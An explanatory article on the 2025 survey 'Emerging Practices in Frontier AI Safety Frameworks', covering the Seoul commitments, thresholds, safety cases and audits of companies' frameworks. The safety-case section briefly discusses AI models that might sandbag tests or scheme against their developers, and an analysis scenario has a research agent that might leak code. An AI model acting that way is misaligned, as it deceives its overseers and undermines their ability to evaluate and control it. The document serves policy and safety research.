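# Tammy Masterson and "Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks"

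## Who is Tammy Masterson, and why was the paper written?

*Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) is a 38-page survey paper by Marie Davidsen Buhl, Ben Bucknall and Tammy Masterson about safety frameworks, the published documents in which AI developers explain how they will identify, assess and manage severe risks from their frontier AI (highly capable general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced existing models). At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which Paris hosted on 10 and 11 February 2025. Most of them had never written one. Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson gathered what companies, governments and researchers had worked out so far about how to write one, and submitted their paper to the preprint server arXiv on 5 February 2025.

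Masterson works at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which describes itself as a research organisation within the government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It was still called the AI Safety Institute when the paper was published. Technology Secretary Peter Kyle announced the new name nine days later, in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. A Singapore government page, Singapore Conference on AI's *Tammy MASTERSON* (2025), lists her as Head of Best Practices in April 2025 and still uses the institute's old name.

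There is little other public record of her work. She wrote a post for AISI's website, *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, with Buhl, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving. It introduces the survey paper and a second paper, on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe in a stated sense. The post is dated 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit began.

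*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international report on technical safety research, also lists Masterson under UK AISI as an individual contributor. A planning committee of eight, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, prepared a consultation draft from existing research agendas and sent it to everyone attending a one-day conference in Singapore on 26 April 2025. Participants could comment in writing and in person, and the list of contributors is a list of those participants. The organisers' page, Singapore Conference on AI's *Participants of SCAI 2025* (2025), has 111 entries, whereas the preprint that Bengio, Wilfred and colleagues (2025) posted in June lists 88 authors. Masterson's listing is therefore good evidence that she took part in the conference and could comment on the draft, but not that she wrote any of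 the text. Nor is it evidence that AISI endorsed the text, since contributors gave their views in their individual capacities.

Her co-authors come from the same small field. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, describes Buhl on its *Marie Buhl* page as a research scholar who works on risk management and the regulation of frontier AI. Bucknall later co-wrote *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a 23-author memo from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative that compares companies' frameworks with formal standards. Buhl submitted the paper to arXiv, but neither the arXiv record nor AISI's page for the paper explains who wrote which part, so its views belong to all three authors.

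### What a safety framework is

Companies give these documents different names. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, keeps an index called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which includes Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. In a typical document, the developer names a severe harm that its models might make possible, such as a large cyberattack, and sets a threshold. The threshold is either a level of model ability (a capability threshold) or a level of risk, stated as the likelihood and severity of the harm (a risk threshold). The developer also says how it will test for the threshold and which mitigations (measures that lower the risk) it will apply. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer puts stronger mitigations in place or stops.

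The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes thresholds, evaluations and mitigation strategies that developers specify before they develop the models concerned. Doing this early matters because a company that has already written down how it will respond to a bad test result has less to argue about when it gets one, and outsiders can hold the company to its plan.

A framework sets policy for a whole company. In the AISI post, Buhl and colleagues suggest that developers use safety cases to determine whether a particular system meets that policy. Not every document about responsible AI counts as a framework. METR did not count IBM's summary of its existing AI governance practices, because IBM had not written it to manage severe risks.

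### The Seoul commitments

The paper was written because of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit. The full text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). It has eight numbered commitments grouped under three outcomes, and five of the eight fall under the first outcome, on managing risk.

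Under Commitment I, signatories agree to assess a frontier model's risks across its lifecycle, always before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should consider the model's capabilities, the context in which they develop and deploy it, and how well their mitigations reduce the risks of foreseeable use and misuse. They should also consider evaluation results, including, as appropriate, those from independent evaluators and their home governments.

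Under Commitment II, each signatory sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, checks whether a model has crossed them, and monitors how close it is to doing so. It should take input from trusted actors in setting the thresholds, explain how it chose them, and give specific examples of situations that would be intolerable. According to a footnote, companies may define thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the context of deployment, as long as it is possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached.

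Under commitment III, signatories explain how they will find and apply mitigations that keep risks within the thresholds. The text offers two examples: changing how a system behaves, and securing the weights of unreleased models. (Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, so anyone who steals them can run it.)

Commitment IV is the strongest. Signatories set out in advance what they will do if a model meets or exceeds a threshold, and they continue developing or deploying it only if they assess that the risk remaining after mitigations would stay below the threshold. If no mitigation can achieve that, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". But each company sets its own threshold, carries out the assessment and decides whether its mitigations suffice, so how much the commitment constrains it depends on how precisely its framework is written.

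Commitment V is to keep investing in the ability to do all of this. Signatories also promise to follow best practice, international standards and scientific work on AI risk as these emerge, and to contribute to them. A survey like the one by Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson helps them do this, since a company can hardly take emerging practice into account if nobody has collected it.

The second outcome, accountability, has one commitment. Under Commitment VI, signatories adhere to Commitments I–V by developing and reviewing internal governance, and by assigning roles, responsibilities and enough resources to the work.

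The third outcome is transparency. Commitment VII asks signatories to tell the public how they are implementing the first six, except where the information would increase risk or its commercial sensitivity is out of proportion to the benefit to society of sharing it. Signatories should still give trusted actors, including their home governments, the details they withhold from the public, "as appropriate". Commitment VIII asks them to explain how, "if at all", outside actors such as governments, academics and civil society take part in assessing the company's risks, the adequacy of its framework and its adherence to it. Read literally, a company could satisfy VIII by saying that no outsider takes part.

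The commitments are voluntary, and the text creates no body to check compliance and no penalty for a breach. It also allows companies to change their approach as the science develops, if they say so publicly and give reasons. In the UK government's press release of 21 May 2024, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Bengio calls the agreement an important step but says other regulatory measures would have to accompany it. In the same release, Ben Garfinkel, the director of GovAI, says he expects the commitments to speed up work on shared standards and help the public judge whether individual companies are doing enough.

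The UK government named sixteen original signatories. Ten are North American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, xAI, IBM, Inflection AI and Cohere. The others are Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. The official page, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records an update on 7 February 2025 that added organisations to the list. MLex (2025), a news service that covers regulation, identified them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI, which brought the total to twenty. If the original deadline also applied to these four, they had three days to publish a framework.

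### How the authors worked

A company writing an AI safety framework in the second half of 2024 had few examples to follow. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), which proposes criteria for judging the quality of these frameworks, reported that four companies had published one by September of that year and described scholarship on the subject as scarce.

Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson drew on the frameworks companies had already published, the literature and standards of risk management, AISI's internal research and the Seoul commitments. They describe "emerging practices", meaning practices that appear promising and are gaining recognition among experts, in three areas: identifying and assessing risk, mitigating it, and governance.

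That definition sets a lower standard than "best practice", and the lower standard was probably right for early 2025. Companies had not been applying safety frameworks for long, so there was little experience to show that one practice worked better than another. A survey of this type can show where companies and researchers agree and gather scattered proposals in one place, but it cannot show that any of the practices reduces risk, because recognition among experts is only evidence of what experts think. The agreement may also be less independent than it looks. A handful of companies wrote the early frameworks, and much of the research on frameworks drew on those documents, so a practice can gain recognition partly because it came first. Readers outside AISI also cannot check its internal research.

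According to the AISI post of 10 February 2025, over 11 frameworks had been published, up from the four that *A Grading Rubric* had counted five months earlier. Over half of the frameworks now public did not exist during the research for *Emerging Practices*. The paper is therefore not an audit of whether the signatories kept their commitments, and it would be a mistake to cite it as one. It also came too late to help much with the first round of frameworks, unless signatories saw drafts. Its natural readers were companies preparing a second version and outsiders who wanted to compare the published frameworks.

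### The 2023 document on emerging processes

The British government had done something similar before. In the autumn of 2023, before the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the Technology Secretary asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies. They did so on 27 October, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The government published a companion guide, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), on the same day. Like the later paper, the guide came out five days before a summit.

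The guide set out nine processes. The first was responsible capability scaling, which is close to what people now call a safety framework. Under this process, an organisation assesses risks before it develops or deploys a model, specifies risk thresholds in advance, commits to particular mitigations at each threshold, reassesses the residual risk, and prepares to pause if the agreed mitigations are not ready. The thresholds should be based on observations specific enough that people with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed them. Organisations can also set them low, as a buffer, so that a fast-improving model does not overshoot the level that matters.

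Many leading companies had already committed to six further processes in July 2023: model evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail or misbehave), reporting and information sharing, security for model weights, a channel for outsiders to report vulnerabilities, identifying AI-generated material, and research on AI risks. The government added two of its own: preventing and monitoring misuse, and controlling and auditing training data.

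Most of this reappears in the Seoul text, though not with equal weight. Responsible capability scaling was expanded into the numbered commitments on assessment, thresholds, mitigations and stopping. The preamble includes the six processes from July 2023 in a list of current best practices that signatories "affirm their commitment to implement". The two processes that the government had added are not listed separately, although commitment I mentions misuse.

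Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson devoted their paper to the first of the nine processes in the UK government's 2023 guide. The paper's scope is narrower than the guide's. Labels for AI-generated images, for instance, have no obvious place in a document about severe risks. The two texts have a similar status. The government presented its guide as a snapshot of promising ideas and a "potential menu" for a very small number of organisations, and said that it should not be read as government policy. Buhl and colleagues offer their paper as an overview of work to date and a starting point for further discussion. A signatory could ignore every practice in the paper without breaking any rule, but it would still have to explain publicly how it planned to meet the eight commitments.

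## What does the paper say a safety framework should contain?

The three areas that Buhl and colleagues set out in *Emerging Practices* correspond closely to the Seoul commitments. Identifying and assessing risk helps a company meet Commitments I and II, mitigation helps it meet III and IV, and governance helps it meet VI to VIII. Commitment V, on investing in better methods, is relevant to the first two areas.

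The Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, an issue brief on what developers should specify in advance, covers the same topics in five components because it splits the first area into identification, thresholds and assessment. Its footnotes match the components to the commitments in nearly the same way, with Commitment V under mitigation. The brief records a preliminary consensus among the Forum's member companies, so its recommendations come from the industry itself. Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson do not necessarily endorse everything that the Forum, METR or GovAI's researchers propose.

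### Identifying and assessing risk

Commitment I does not specify a method for finding the risks that signatories must assess. This is a gap because a company will only test for harms it has thought of. The Frontier Model Forum wants every framework to cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It says increasingly autonomous systems may be added, but sees no broad consensus on further areas. Companies use threat modelling to turn broad concerns into something they can test. They work with experts in the field to trace the pathways through which a model could cause harm, then decide what to test for and how to block each pathway.

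In practice, the search seems fairly loose. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, finds that some developers' frameworks mention workshops and exercises with experts, internal discussions and expert forecasting. Mylius credits this list to METR and to a 2025 work by Buhl and colleagues, very probably *Emerging Practices*. The list is more specific than Commitment I, but Mylius objects that none of these methods is systematic, as international risk management guidelines require. Mylius argues that without a systematic process, a company cannot be highly confident that it has missed nothing important.

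Mylius's alternative is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method already used by engineers in aviation, rail and defence. The analyst starts with an unacceptable loss and the hazards that could lead to it, then maps who or what controls each part of the system. For every control action, the analyst asks whether omitting it, performing it wrongly, mistiming it, or continuing it for too long or too short a time could lead to a hazard. Finally, the analyst works out how each of these failures could happen.

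Mylius tried this on a scenario from an earlier paper, in which an AI agent does research inside a company and might leak its code. The resulting list of failures includes one that no test of the model's abilities would reveal, which is that the team in charge of the safeguards is slow to shut the agent down after an attempted leak. Because the exercise covers a single scenario on paper, it is better evidence that STPA identifies plausible failures than that using it would make a company safer.

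Existing risk management standards do not transfer easily to frontier AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that most AI risk management standards predate frontier AI and deal with narrow systems. It also finds that frontier companies' new practices often fit poorly with established risk management and may even undermine it. A company that wants to follow both may have to choose between them on some points.

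After identifying the risks, a company has to decide when to test for them. Commitment I requires an assessment before deployment. The Forum suggests that companies also set an interval in advance, for example a new assessment each time a model's relevant capabilities double, quadruple or increase sixfold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares published frameworks, also includes concrete timelines for testing. It lists full elicitation as well, which means testing a model in a way that does not underestimate what it can do. This matters because people who want to misuse a model may spend months finding the prompts and tools that get the most out of it, while the company's testers may have had a week.

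### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Test results mean little until a company has decided which results would be unacceptable. Commitment II doesn't specify the type of threshold, and most developers have chosen capability thresholds, which *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the most common approach in safety frameworks. Risk is the underlying concern, and capability is only one of the things that determine it, but *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains that a model's capabilities are easier to evaluate than its risk.

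A capability threshold is much easier to check than a risk threshold, because the company can give the model a set of tasks and grade the answers. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) includes a sample safety case that defines unacceptable risk as a probability of at least one in ten million per year (10⁻⁷) that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. If, purely for illustration, ten groups a year tried to cause such an event with the model's help, the model would reach the threshold by raising each group's chance of success by about 10⁻⁷ ÷ 10 = 10⁻⁸, or one in a hundred million. No experiment with volunteers could detect such a small difference. The company would have to estimate how many groups will try, how far they would get on their own and how much the model adds, and it would be unsure of all of these figures.

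Capability thresholds are convenient, but the same capability can be dangerous in one setting and fairly harmless in another. A model that only vetted researchers can use poses less risk than an identical one that anybody can download, yet both are on the same side of a capability threshold. The Forum accepts that these thresholds are a proxy for risk, but still calls them current best practice and says that research on the alternatives is ongoing.

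Companies can use both risk and capability thresholds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes how they can first decide how much risk is tolerable and then work out which capabilities would exceed that level. In an OECD.AI article on discussions at the Paris summit, also called *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, several participants said that translating between the two kinds of threshold is difficult. Uncertainty about how to model risk has led developers to set thresholds in different ways. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* suggests starting with a small, defined set of scenarios, because modeling every possible scenario is extremely difficult.

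A company also needs a baseline for measuring the risk its model adds. It might use a fixed starting point, or a moving baseline that includes other companies' existing models. The Frontier Model Forum says in a separate report that a moving baseline lets companies respond to changing circumstances but may also allow "risk creep", in which risk rises gradually because each new model could look acceptable if it is only slightly more dangerous than the last. The Forum treats the choice of baseline as unresolved, and Commitment II does not mention it.

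### Mitigating risk

Commitments III and IV cover mitigation. The Forum advises companies to describe the mitigations planned for each threshold, as far as they can without making them less effective. A detailed public account of a misuse filter, for example, would help people get around it. The Forum separates security measures, which stop someone from stealing a dangerous model, from deployment measures, which limit what users can do with it. A company needs both, because filters on its own service don't affect a stolen copy running elsewhere.

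Risk thresholds and capability thresholds need different tests. Commitment IV's condition that residual risk stay below the threshold makes sense for a risk threshold, since good safeguards lower risk. But securing a model's weights or filtering its answers does not make the model less capable, so a model that has crossed a capability threshold stays above it. The company then has to judge whether its safeguards are adequate for a model that capable. The Forum's brief has a separate rule for each case, and under both, a company without effective safeguards takes "appropriate action", such as restricting further development and public deployment.

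"Appropriate action" is weaker than the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy such a model at all. According to METR, companies' policies commonly include a commitment to halt development if worrying capabilities emerge before the mitigations are ready. The Forum also suggests that a framework may set out criteria for deciding that a model is safe enough to resume work on. That would be useful, because a company would otherwise have to choose those criteria during the pause, while under commercial pressure.

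### An illustration: a model that might help make a biological weapon

For example, a company training a model that knows biology well might worry that the model could help a person with no scientific training make a biological weapon. Under Commitment I, the company would ask biologists and security experts which obstacles stop such a person today, and which of these a knowledgeable assistant could remove. It would test the model on those points during training and again before release, using testers who try hard to get the model's best performance. It would also consider who will have access, since a public chatbot reaches many more people than a tool for a few hospitals.

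The company sets a capability threshold before seeing any results, as Commitment II requires. The model reaches the threshold if it can give a non-expert enough help to get past an obstacle that would otherwise have stopped them. The company explains the choice, consults its home government where appropriate, and sets a lower warning level to see how close the model is getting. The wording still leaves room for argument. If non-experts with the model do somewhat better than non-experts with a search engine, someone has to decide whether the difference is large enough to meet the threshold.

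For Commitment III, the company plans to train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor conversations for attempted misuse, and protect the weights from theft. When the model crosses the threshold, Commitment IV applies, and the company asks outside testers to defeat its safeguards. If the testers still get the dangerous help, the company does not release the model. It may improve the safeguards and repeat the test, or offer the model only to vetted laboratories if it assesses that the remaining risk would be tolerable. If neither option works, it stops developing the model and does not deploy it.

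The company never needs anyone else's permission, so a reader of its framework would want to know who inside the company can say no.

### Governance

Commitment VI tells signatories to assign roles and responsibilities but does not suggest what these should be. The Frontier Model Forum's brief is not much more specific. It says frameworks "may" list the company's measures for ensuring internal compliance and should specify internal and external oversight "as appropriate". A company could follow this advice and still let the executive responsible for selling a model decide whether to release it.

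The Forum's brief says companies should indicate how outsiders helped to develop the framework, which goes little further than Commitment VIII on outside scrutiny. An outside reviewer could also check whether a company follows its own framework. Two signatories, Anthropic and G42, had already committed to commission such reviews when *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) appeared.

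Commitment VII recognises in general terms that transparency involves a trade-off. The Forum wants companies to consider publishing information about their risk assessments and evaluations, but gives two reasons for holding some of it back. People might learn something dangerous from detailed results, and published test questions can end up in the training data of later models, which spoils the test. A company can partly avoid these problems by reporting that a safeguard brought a model up to the required standard while keeping the test private, though outsiders then have to take its word for the result.

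Frameworks also need a procedure for changing them, because the science moves quickly and a threshold that looks sensible one year may look misplaced the next. The Seoul text requires a public explanation of changes, and the Forum also wants a framework to specify how updates happen, including any events that trigger one and any special approvals. METR's comparison lists intentions to update the policy periodically, with a protocol for doing so, as a common element. The protocol matters more than the intention, because a threshold doesn't constrain a company that can quietly move it after a model has crossed it.

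### Testing one system against a framework

Masterson and her AISI co-authors propose using safety cases to check an individual model against a company's framework. Buhl and colleagues explain in the AISI post that showing a system is safe takes a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the two. For the invented biology model, the claim might be that the model, as the public will use it, cannot get a non-expert past any of the obstacles the experts identified. The evidence would include the test results. For the argument, the company would have to explain why those tests are a good guide to what a real attacker could do.

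The writer sends the safety case to a red team, which looks for weaknesses and either returns it with feedback or approves it. An approved case goes to the decision-maker, who can also send it back. According to the AISI post, safety cases will probably be most useful inside companies for now, though outsiders might see them later. They can also help after a model is released. If somebody posts a way around the model's safeguards on social media, the response team can check whether the safety case allowed for this and decide whether the existing safeguards are sufficient.

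In the 2024 GovAI paper, Buhl and colleagues say that a safety case must show that the company followed its own rules and also justify the framework by explaining why a system that complies with it avoids unacceptable risk. The reviewer starts by assuming that the system is unsafe. The case is also valid only within limits. Their sample allows for a year of improvements in prompting and supporting software, after which the developer must write a new one. *Safety Cases*, companion work at AISI by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, argues that safety cases can support the Seoul commitments, and Commitment IV is the obvious place for them because it depends on the company's own assessment of residual risk.

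Safety cases spread through other industries after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that following design rules was enough. According to the GovAI paper, practitioners mostly consider them effective, but there is little empirical evidence either way. The paper also cites critics who say safety cases give false assurance because adequate ones are very difficult to write and review.

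The difficulty is even greater for frontier AI. AISI acknowledges in its post that nobody yet knows how to write robust arguments that these systems are safe, so nobody can write a full and correct safety case. It does not know how to specify the main claim, which notation to use, how to quantify confidence in an argument, or how far arguments and evaluations generalise. It also asks how much anyone can rely on capability evaluations, whether testers are eliciting everything a model can do, and whether future models might sandbag, or deliberately underperform on tests. AISI is optimistic that writing sketches and templates will solve many of these problems. Greenblatt is less hopeful in a 2025 piece that Mylius cites, and considers high-assurance safety cases from AI companies unlikely because it is so hard to secure models well enough and to deal with models that scheme against their developers.

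The questions about evaluations are the most pressing, because the simplest safety case depends entirely on evaluations. This case, which the GovAI paper calls an inability argument, is that the system is safe because it is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. The argument fails if the tests miss a capability. Once a model is capable of serious harm, the company has to show instead that its safeguards work or that the model will not use that capability. The GovAI paper said in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to assure the safety of such systems reliably.

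## How has the paper been used, and how do companies' frameworks measure up?

The International AI Safety Report, a review of research with an advisory panel from 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN, uses *Emerging Practices* to describe what companies' frameworks contain, not to show that the practices work. In a November 2025 update, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) cite it as evidence that frameworks vary in scope and detail, and that some developers cover risks beyond the usual CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour.

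In the full report of February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the differences between companies' frameworks in more detail. Companies define their risk levels differently and test at different intervals. Some leave a buffer between the level at which a test triggers a warning and the level that matters. Some promise to delete a model's weights where others would only pause. Bengio, Clare and colleagues consider the effectiveness of frameworks uncertain.

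This is not an outside endorsement of the survey, because AISI staff served in the secretariat for both documents. Bucknall was also in the writing group for the update and led a chapter of the 2026 report. The writers had full discretion over the content, but the field is small and the same people are often involved.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, a May 2025 paper, states that safety frameworks "have emerged as a best practice". It cites METR, the Frontier Model Forum and a 2025 work by Buhl and colleagues, very probably *Emerging Practices*. The claim goes further than the word "emerging" in that survey's title, and is fair only if "best practice" means what leading companies do.

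### What a compliance review checks

In a third-party compliance review, an independent reviewer checks whether a company follows its own framework. A company that passes could still fail an adequacy review, which would address the harder question of whether the framework, as the company applies it, is good enough for the risks.

A reviewer might start with organisation charts and published policies, then read internal reports, interview staff and inspect the company's monitoring systems or code. To assess this evidence, the reviewer could turn each promise in the framework into a specific control and check whether the company has it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* describes weaker and stronger versions of such a review. In the weakest, an accounting firm reads documents about the company's structure at no fixed interval, the company tells the public only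 that a review took place, and a bad result doesn't delay any development or deployment decisions. In the strongest, accountants and technical experts examine everything once a year, and the company delays certain development or deployment decisions until it complies in key areas.

Reviewers have a conflict of interest because the company picks and pays them, and they would like to be hired again. Reviews can also leak sensitive information. During a cloud security review, an Amazon Web Services insider noticed a misconfiguration and later used it to get at Capital One's banking data. The most important problem here, though, is that frameworks can be vague. If a framework says that a company "may" consult outside experts, the company complies whether it consults them or not, so readers learn little from a clean review.

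### Who has published a framework

By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, according to METR. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) still used that count in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, a paper for a June 2026 conference, and concluded that the other eight had failed to honour their commitment. By elimination, the eight are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI.

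The number of companies with published frameworks had already reached twelve in May 2025, and AISI had counted more than eleven on the day the Paris summit began. So almost every company that published a framework did so by the deadline. Hardly any of the rest did so afterward, which is about what one would expect given that the promise carried no penalty.

AI companies' earlier voluntary commitments to the White House had a similar history. A study cited in the November update by Bengio and colleagues found that the companies kept some much better than others. They did best on marking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights, one of the two mitigations the Seoul text gives as examples.

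### What the twelve frameworks contain

METR went through the twelve published frameworks looking for nine elements. The table gives its counts, with the companies that lack each element.

| Element | Frameworks with it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment mitigations | 12 | None |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
| Plans for updating the framework | 12 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
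| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Full elicitation in tests | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |

The two rows on halting relate directly to Commitment IV, the strongest promise the companies made in Seoul, which was not to develop or deploy a model they cannot make safe enough. Only six of the twelve published frameworks set conditions for halting both development and deployment. These are the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. The other six lack at least one of the two conditions, and Cohere's lacks both.

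METR's method is generous, because an element counts as present however loosely the company words it. SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, used a much more detailed method. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria covering risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. They adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, they published the quotation they relied on, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement.

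The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for risks not yet identified, and all of them scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Most described research they hoped to do, instead of mitigations, for loss of control over an AI system. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic documented anything like a senior executive in charge of risk.

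The two studies differ most clearly on governance. METR found accountability in all twelve frameworks, while the median governance score from Stelling and colleagues was 20%. Both results can be right, because METR looked for a stated intention to have some kind of oversight, while SaferAI examined who does the overseeing, whom they report to and whether they can stop anything.

*Emerging Practices* can be a sound survey even though the median company scored 18% in SaferAI's audit, because a practice could qualify for the survey even if most companies ignored it. SaferAI scored each company on how much it had put into its own framework. It also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion. That company would get 51%, almost three times the median. Much of what SaferAI looks for therefore already exists somewhere in the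 industry, and a survey is a reasonable way to help companies find it.

Companies could improve their frameworks only so much by copying one another, though. A framework that combined the best of all of them would score 75% on governance, where companies can borrow from other industries, but only 28% on risk analysis and evaluation, presumably because nobody has worked out how to do it yet.

The percentages call for some caution. The benchmark comes from a risk management framework that Campos and colleagues proposed in 2025, and three of its authors also worked on the audit, so SaferAI was marking companies against its own idea of what they should do. Stelling and colleagues accept that scoring involves judgement and that low marks may be natural in a young field. They also scored documents rather than conduct, and a company might do more or less than it has written down.

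Ziosi and colleagues, including Bucknall, reached a similar conclusion when they compared the frameworks with formal standards. Zhang and colleagues summarise the comparison as finding that frameworks increasingly share a broad structure but differ in terminology and specificity, and generally do not refer to the wider literature on risk management. This fits the audit's results fairly well. If companies drew on one another's frameworks rather than on the standards, one would expect the frameworks to look alike and to score badly against other industries' practices.

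### The objection from MIRI

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer doubt that companies' frameworks do even the basic job of risk management. They wrote the piece for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), but it gives their own views rather than those of MIRI as a whole. They criticise the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, not the AISI survey. They think a company should estimate the total risk that its work poses to society and stop if this exceeds the expected benefit. None of the five frameworks describes how to produce such an estimate.

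To make one, a company would have to ask how likely it is to overlook a dangerous capability altogether, how likely its tests are to miss one that it did think of, and how likely its mitigations are to fall short when the tests work. Small chances of failure at each step add up, and a framework that treats each step as reliable leaves out this combined risk. If, purely for illustration, each step had a 10% chance of failing when the ones before it had worked, the whole process would fail 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27% of the time.

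Much of their evidence comes from the wording of the frameworks. Companies write that a safeguard applies to models "reaching" a threshold, but they can only know that they have assessed a model as reaching it. Several frameworks also treat a test result as the upper limit of what a model can do, when it is only a lower bound.

Collman and colleagues' best example is Anthropic's policy of March 2025. In it, Anthropic said it would make a compelling case that none of the threats left out of its evaluations posed a substantial risk. Yet it left out highly persuasive AI models on the grounds that nobody understood them well enough. They point out that this lack of understanding is no reason to think the danger is small.

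That criticism seems right, and SaferAI's near-zero scores on unknown risks also support it. The demand for numbers is harder to judge. A figure for total risk would rest on several guesses, and a company could easily choose guesses that suited it. Collman and colleagues reply that other people can criticise a written guess and the company can revise it, and that NASA publishes estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure for its own difficult projects.

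They also suspect that companies avoid the numbers because honest ones would show that the companies ought to stop. This is more speculative, and will mainly persuade readers who already agree that superintelligence would most likely end in disaster. Their five documents also included an old one, OpenAI's framework of December 2023, which OpenAI has since replaced.

### Commitment IV in practice

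Frameworks have affected at least some decisions. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models might help someone make a biological weapon. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with tighter security for the weights and stronger defences against attempts to get around its safeguards. It acted before it knew that the model had crossed the threshold, which is how a cautious framework should work. But the companies could add these safeguards and still release their models, so they did not face the most demanding case under Commitment IV, in which a company has to choose between releasing a model and keeping its word.

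In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic cited collective action problems, in which a company that stops alone loses ground and may not make anyone safer if its competitors carry on. METR's policy director worried that without fixed thresholds, risk could rise gradually without any single moment that required action. Collman and colleagues noticed that Anthropic had already removed a promise to plan its finances so that it could afford a pause. The Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they publicly explain why, and Anthropic gave a reason, but Commitment IV contains no exception for what competitors do. Anthropic's policy is now weaker than its Seoul promise, although the company would break that promise only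 if it went ahead with a model whose risks it could not keep below its threshold.

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after rating the model Critical for cyber risk. The rating alone does not show a breach of Commitment IV. Under Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which METR quoted in December 2025, Critical is a level of capability. A model that reaches it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, even during development, but the framework does not forbid releasing the model once those safeguards are good enough. Whether OpenAI kept to Commitment IV therefore depends on whether Astra's safeguards met the standard. OpenAI wrote that standard and judged for itself whether Astra met it. An independent reviewer with access to the evidence could say more, but would first have to decide what "sufficiently" means.

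### Legal rules

Some governments have started to turn frameworks into legal duties. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer sets thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, according to Stelling and colleagues, who add that it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

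This gives frameworks a force that the Seoul commitments lacked, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a precise threshold is easier to break than a vague one. New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same text, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

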